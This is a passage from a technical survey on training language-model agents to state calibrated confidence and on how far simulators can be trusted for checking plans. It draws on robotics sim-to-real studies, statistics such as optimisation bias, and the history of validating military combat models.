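The corrections so far leave the model unchanged. In October 2026 Hathidara trained agents so that their stated confidence would match how whole attempts turned out. At every step the agent chose an action and stated, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the attempt would eventually succeed. When the attempt ended, each step earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the confidence as a fraction and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. As with the squared penalty for overconfident answers, the agent does best by stating its true chance of success.

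The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The three environments were ALFWorld (household tasks in text), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). In the first experiment, the model learned from recorded attempts. The table shows how well its confidence at individual steps separated successful attempts from failed ones, and how often the 10% of steps where it was most confident came from successful attempts, compared with the average step.

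| Environment | AUROC before | AUROC after | Most confident tenth, before | Most confident tenth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 1.55 times average | 4.33 times average |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 1.57 times average | 4.35 times average |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 1.11 times average | 4.35 times average |

These gains come partly from how long an attempt has run. An attempt still going after 40 steps is probably failing. A formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, beating the trained model in the first two environments. After Hathidara statistically removed the effect of time, the trained model still scored 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained one scored close to 0.5.

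In the second experiment, the agent learned from its own live attempts in ALFWorld. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the form of the reward. Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence dropped from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but answering 5.7% every time would have scored 0.054. Recalibration could have achieved most of the improvement without any training.

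The agent got somewhat better at telling which attempts would succeed, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the tenth of these steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. In ALFWorld the agent mostly improved at recognising which tasks would fail. In TextWorld it also got better at separating good and bad attempts at the same task, mainly at the first step. The training did not lower the agent's success rate, which stayed close to 20% in ALFWorld.

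The equivalent for a model that judges fixed plans would be to train it on several plans for the same delivery, with the simulator's results as labels. This would reward the model for telling a good route from a bad one to the same address.

### Sending failures back to the planner

Besides showing whether a plan succeeds, a simulator records where the drone was, what it hit and when, and the planner can use this record to write a better plan. Writing down the state before each action, as in Lu and colleagues' kitchen setting, can prevent some failures before a run, but only running the plan shows its physical effects.

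*SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit on a real robot arm. From one image with depth information, the system builds a physics simulation of the objects on the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes ten sequences of actions, the simulator runs them, and the model gets back pictures, object positions and the actions. It then writes a new sequence, up to three times, until it judges that a simulated run has succeeded. The real arm moves only after that. The researchers also tested two simpler versions. In one, the model used the simulated results to pick the best of its first proposals, without revising them. In the other, it had no simulation and evaluated its proposals by reasoning alone. The table gives successes in ten real trials.

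| Task | No simulation | Simulation, no revision | Simulation and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a carton without toppling it | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Stack one bowl in another | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Lean a box upright against another | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Bend a rope into a U | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Squeeze dough into a square | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Push a bottle around an obstacle | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Sweep coffee beans into a box | 2 | 7 | 7 |
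| Total out of 70 | 10 | 32 | 50 |

Using simulated results only to choose among the model's first proposals brought 22 more successes, and letting the model revise its proposals added another 18. Revision helped most where none of the first proposals was likely to be good enough, as with the bottle and the obstacle. In the carton task, the simulated carton fell over when the arm pushed near the top, so the model moved the push lower. More feedback didn't always help. With 20 first proposals instead of ten, successes in bowl stacking fell from six to two, perhaps because the model had too much to read.

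The level of detail in the feedback also matters. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) uses language models to plan for systems with several physical components. When the system got detailed feedback and could replan, it succeeded on 76.4% of tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 81.4% with Qwen3.7-Plus and 87.9% with GPT-5. For all three models, success was lowest when the system couldn't replan, and second lowest when it could replan but got only simple feedback.

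Feedback can be made more precise by having the planner state what it expects from each action. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) had models plan up to five actions at a time, with an expected result for most of them, such as "the cup is in the oven". When the observation didn't match, the system stopped and planned again from there. Compared with carrying out each batch unchecked, this raised average scores from 83.6 to 88.6 in ALFWorld and from 56.6 to 67.8 in EB-Habitat, a household simulation with images. The method changes the plan during the run, so it doesn't test a fixed plan. But the first mismatch in a simulated run would also show a planner which line to rewrite.

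Revising a plan creates a new source of overconfidence, because the planner may fit the plan to the test runs. Suppose the simulator replays the same 20 sets of gusts after every revision. In flight 7, a gust pushes the drone towards a balcony after 40 seconds, so the planner delays a turn by three seconds. Flight 7 now succeeds in simulation, but the delay may not help tomorrow, when the gusts will come at other times.

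Drawing new gusts for every revision doesn't solve the problem if the planner keeps the version with the best result. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a route, each with a true success rate of 70%, and flies each one 20 times. The highest-scoring version will succeed in about 88% of its flights on average. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this simulation optimisation bias. It is the expected score of the winner in the sampled runs minus the true expected score of the best possible choice, and it is never negative.

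As with the choice among five routes, the remedy is to run the finished plan again and count only the new runs. If the planner revises a failed plan after seeing why it failed, the next version needs new runs because the old ones shaped the revision. Reshuffling the old runs isn't a safe substitute. In one set of tests in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), resampled versions of a model had as much of this bias as the original. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) warns that holding data back can work badly when data are scarce, but a simulator can usually produce more runs with more computing time.

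Liu and colleagues used a stricter test, recording their 50 successes on a real robot arm rather than in the simulation used for revision. Some plans that worked in the simulator failed on the real arm. New simulated runs could not have revealed these failures, because a plan that relies on an error in the simulator will benefit from it in every run.

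## How far the simulator can be trusted as the reference

Suppose a language model gives one of the pharmacy's routes a 90% chance of delivery, but the route succeeds in only 60% of simulated flights. At least one figure is wrong, and we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If the route would really succeed 80% of the time, the simulator is further off than the model. Changing the model's estimate to match the simulator would then take it from 10 points too high to 20 points too low. More simulated flights wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would only measure the simulator's success rate more precisely.

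### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a program computes its equations correctly. Without air resistance, a dropped parcel falls about 19.6 metres in two seconds, so a program that gives a different answer has a bug. Validation checks the equations against the world. A drone simulator may correctly solve equations that treat the wind as the same everywhere, but real wind blows faster between tall buildings.

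The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) defines validation in terms of accuracy for a "specific intended use". The simulator with uniform wind might therefore be good enough for deliveries across farmland but misleading in a city centre.

Adding detail to a simulator can make it less accurate, because each detail needs numbers that somebody has to measure or guess. If a result is the product of ten factors, each independently off by about 5%, it will typically be off by about 16%. A cruder simulator that uses one overall measurement, accurate to 10%, would do better. Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, found this fault in American combat models. Funders preferred detailed weapon-by-weapon calculations, which added uncertain numbers and often predicted losses far above any in the historical record.

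Realistic visuals don't guarantee that a simulator can be trusted. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a benchmark of video-generating simulators in which visual quality was only weakly to moderately related to usefulness for robots.

### The same robots in simulation and reality

In robotics, researchers can run the same control program on a simulated arm and a real one. *GSWorld* (2025) gives success rates for two such programs, ACT and π0, on four tasks.

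| Task | ACT: real | ACT: simulated | π0: real | π0: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a box | 50% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Pour sauce | 40% | 28% | 60% | 40% |
| Stack cans | 50% | 42% | 40% | 32% |
| Arrange cans | 60% | 48% | 60% | 50% |

The correlation between the simulated and real rates across the eight pairs is 0.87, but the simulated rate is lower than the real one every time, by between 6 and 20 points. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because it measures only how closely the rates rise and fall together. A judge whose stated probabilities were exactly right about the real robot would therefore appear about 10 points overconfident when tested against this simulator.

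On two tasks in *DREAM* (2026), the correlations between simulated and real success were 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case. The simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gave scores slightly higher than real ones, so no single correction will work for every simulator.

The correlation between simulated and real performance isn't always high. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reported a correlation of −0.475 for a general simulated benchmark and 0.895 for a simulation that copied the real setup. *X2Real* (2026) reported 0.96 for general tasks, but only 0.74 with three precision tasks added, on which the robot did badly in simulation.

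*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using the same five control programs. The simulators' average rank correlations with real results were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. When the researchers changed the lighting and other visual conditions, the program that came last on the real robot came second in one simulator. The real rankings are also uncertain, because each is based on only about 45 runs per program.

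Most of these studies measured only success. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also counted violations of safety rules, such as knocking something over on the way to the goal. It tested three control programs in 12 matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs in each.

| Measure | Correlation between simulation and reality | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
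| Success without a violation | 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| Violation rate | 0.09 | −0.51 to 0.63 |

The simulator was good at showing which program succeeded more often, but its violation rates were practically unrelated to the real ones. In six comparisons, one program had fewer violations than another in simulation, but the same was true on the real robot in only two of them. This is a serious problem for using simulation to measure trajectory-level risk. The same kinds of accident occurred in both settings, so the simulator was still useful for finding out what could go wrong.

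Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because a program judged violations in simulation and a human operator judged them on the real robot. Peng and colleagues also matched the scenes only approximately.

The figures may not carry over to fixed plans, because these control programs react to camera images and a fixed plan doesn't. Errors in the simulated images can't make a fixed plan fail, but the plan also can't correct its course when the simulated friction is wrong. Direct evidence is scarce. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that most results for language-model agents that write robot code come from simulation alone.

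### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

A few real trials can correct a simulator, just as simulations can correct a judge. Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials with this method, but they also found a case where it gave no reduction. Their robot had to put various objects in a box, starting from four positions. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.59. When they left out one position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and adding simulations no longer helped.

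The fourth position was difficult both in simulation and in reality, which probably accounted for most of the original correlation. The simulator could distinguish a hard position from easy ones but couldn't predict the smaller differences among the easy ones. A pharmacy choosing among five similar routes needs a simulator that can predict differences that small.

With unlimited simulation, the basic correction beats real trials alone only if

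Var(Y − F) < Var(Y)

where Y is the real score and F the simulated one. Writing out the left side gives the condition

ρ > σ_F / (2σ_Y)

where ρ is the correlation and the σs are the standard deviations of the two scores. If both scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. A constant error does no harm here, because it doesn't affect the variance. A simulator that is always ten points too low is therefore more useful than one that is right on average but unpredictably wrong about individual cases.

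Checking a simulator takes many real trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs, and that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred matched pairs. Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed. In one comparison, 18 trials scored this way were enough to establish a difference that would have taken 80 trials with pass-or-fail scores.

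### Combat models on a "base of sand"

Nobody can fly the same air attack against a real enemy 30 times, so combat modellers rely on historical battles, weapon tests, other simulations and expert opinion. Cady (2018), in *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition*, concludes that none of these sources alone adequately describes how weapon systems behave in combat across a wide range of conditions.

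Concern that models of war lack empirical support dates back to at least the 1970s. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) reports that in 1975 John Stockfisch, writing for the research organisation RAND, wanted to move talent from model building to empirical work. In 1980 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called the scientific understanding of conventional war "relatively primitive".

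The best-known criticism is the RAND paper by Davis and Blumenthal, who had worked on such models themselves. They argued that the Department of Defense spent little on evidence about how combat works, and that military organisations might accept a new model because its results matched those of the old one or a senior officer's impressions. In 1989, estimates of the smallest force NATO could safely keep ranged from 15 to 45 divisions. In November 1990, as the United States considered attacking Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts were using models that dealt almost entirely with American defence.

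According to the paper, the raw ratio of forces had no relationship to who won past battles, but the results made sense once models accounted for terrain, preparation and training. Some of those values may be known only after the battle, though, so a model can be better at explaining a result than at predicting one.

In December 2018 three Army analysts, Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer, replied to a later version of the criticism from the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat. The Institute's *Physics-based Aspects of Combat* (2019) quotes them as saying that developers validate the parts of a model that lend themselves to it, such as the physics, with data from an accredited source. They found human behaviour harder to validate. The Institute's *Historical Demonstrations?* (2019) reports that they also wrote that simulations had reproduced historical battles,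 but that this was "not a requirement".

The Dupuy Institute answered that testing only the physics leaves out the people who fight. In *Engaging the Phalanx (part 7 of 7)* (2019), it also complained that the reply hardly discussed the base-of-sand problem. The institute has an interest in the argument because it promotes the use of historical data, including databases of the Ardennes and Kursk campaigns designed for validating models (*Category Modeling, Simulation & Wargaming*).

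The Army analysts' position is reasonable for comparing two missiles, which doesn't require a model of morale. It is weaker for judging a whole plan, because success may depend on whether a commander hesitates or a unit retreats. Reproducing one old battle wouldn't show that the simulator can judge plans reliably, especially if the modellers knew the result and could adjust the model until it matched.

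### Current official practice

The US Department of Defense now guards against that kind of adjustment. Its *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) forbids validating a simulation with the data used to create, fit or train it. The manual covers simulations that replace live data in important weapon tests. It requires developers to compare simulated results with live ones, state the conditions they tested and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

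Where no live data exist for a particular use, developers can check the simulator with sensitivity analysis, more detailed models or expert review, but the lack of live data may prevent official approval for that use. Expert review relies on human judgement, which makes the simulator a less independent check on a language-model judge.

The separate DoD instruction on simulations applies more widely. It requires that simulations be approved for a specific purpose, and gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately. These requirements don't show how well any particular combat model predicts battles.

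### The opponent can decide which plan wins

Suppose a simulator gives two attack plans these chances of success.

| Plan | Against a static defence | Against a mobile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Northern attack | 80% | 30% |
| Southern attack | 60% | 55% |

The northern attack is better only if the chance of a static defence is above 5/9, or about 56%. The simulator can estimate the four success rates, but the chance of a static defence has to come from intelligence about the enemy. A language model that prefers the southern attack may expect a different defence. Changing the defender could also reverse which planner looked better in the air-attack study.

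Modellers may also assume that the enemy would act as they would. Davis and Blumenthal report that major exercises limited the speed of simulated Soviet attacks to what Western officers considered realistic, although Soviet doctrine called for faster ones. A defence plan could look safe in such an exercise because the attackers arrived later than their doctrine called for.

### Plans that nobody may change

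Real operators, unlike the simulated crews in the air-attack study, can change a plan when something goes wrong. Suppose a route over a river succeeds in 75% of simulated flights and a route over a park succeeds in 70%. If half of the failing flights over the park could land, wait for the wind to drop and carry on, the park route's success rate would rise to 85%. The river route has nowhere to land, so it would stay at 75% and rank below the park route.

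To predict how a plan would turn out in real use, the simulator needs a rule for changing the plan, such as landing when the charge falls below 20%. Reporting success with and without this rule would show how much the results depend on it.

### Plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes

A planner that tries many options in a simulator may settle on one that works only because the simulator is wrong. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), robots had to find their way through simulated buildings. The simulator let them slide along walls they hit, and they learned to use this as a shortcut. With the original settings, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. Tuning the simulator raised the correlation to 0.844, but the researchers chose the settings to increase this number, so it may somewhat overstate how well the simulator predicts real success.

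A drone planner could make a similar mistake if the simulator left out the turbulence near buildings. The search would favour routes close to walls because they are shorter.

Training can also improve simulated results more than real ones. In *SimFoundry* (2026), training a robot's control program on simulated examples raised its success rate from 30% to 61% in simulation, but only from 28% to 46% in reality. The program may have exploited the simulator's errors, or it may have adapted to the look of simulated images. On tasks left out of the training, simulated success fell from 37% to 33% and real success stayed at 26%.

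*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) uses many automatically generated scenes, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of any one scene. Varied scenes won't help if they all share faulty physics. A second simulator with different physics code would be a better check, and real trials would be better still.

### Testing how much the answer depends on assumptions

Without real trials, a team can at least use sensitivity testing to check whether its conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the simulator. For the drone, the team might vary air resistance, battery capacity, gust strength and starting position. For an attack plan, it would also vary the opponent's tactics and reaction speed.

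Changing one condition at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the drone normally lands with 10% of its charge left. A headwind and a cold battery each use another 7 points. The drone can still land with either problem alone, but it runs out of charge if both occur.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten settings with three values each have 59,049 combinations. The DoD manual suggests space-filling designs, which spread a limited number of tests across the whole range. A common one is the Latin hypercube. A team that can run 100 combinations divides the range of each setting into 100 slices, uses every slice once, and pairs the slices of different settings at random. It then flies each combination several times, because the gusts vary from flight to flight.

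The results shouldn't be reduced to one average. If the drone succeeds 95% of the time with low air resistance and 55% with high, the average is 75%. The real drone has only one level of air resistance, and measuring it would show which figure is closer. Reporting only the 75% average would wrongly suggest that one flight in four fails through bad luck.

Cady tested this kind of dependence by running JCATS, a US combat simulation, with two sets of inputs. One was the simulation's standard data. The other was based on hit rates, rates of fire, spacing and speed measured in mock battles at the Army's National Training Center. Across 300 runs with different missions, enemies and terrain, the choice of data had a statistically significant effect on every outcome studied, including the ratio of losses between the two sides. Mock battles differ from real ones, so the test doesn't show which set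 of inputs is right.

Sensitivity testing also helps interpret disagreements between the simulator and a language model. If a route's simulated success rate stays between 50% and 70% under all plausible settings, the language model's estimate of 90% is probably too high. If the rate ranges from 50% to 95%, the simulator can't show that the estimate is wrong. Even the narrower range may be wrong if the simulator leaves out something that affects success, such as other aircraft.

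### Why a flawed simulator can still be the better reference

The Dupuy Institute's *TDI Friday Read* (2019) asks why an expert couldn't replace the model if the expert's opinion can replace proper validation. It also asks whether all models are just expert judgement turned into numbers. That may be close to the truth for some combat models, but turning judgement into numbers still makes it easier to test. If an expert sets the chance of a hit at 60%, a critic can change it to 40%, run the same battles again and see whether the preferred plan still wins.

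Researchers can also find and correct a particular mistake in a simulator. Once they knew that simulated robots were sliding along walls, they could change how collisions worked and repeat the tests. A language model that overrates routes near buildings has no equivalent setting. A new prompt or further training might fix those estimates but change others, and the model's stated reasons for a score may not be what produced it.

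A simulator has this advantage only if people can see its assumptions, which they can't do with the unpublished weights in the air-attack study. Davis and Blumenthal wanted combat models that outsiders could understand, compare and change, and wanted people to use them to explore possibilities rather than as "answer machines".
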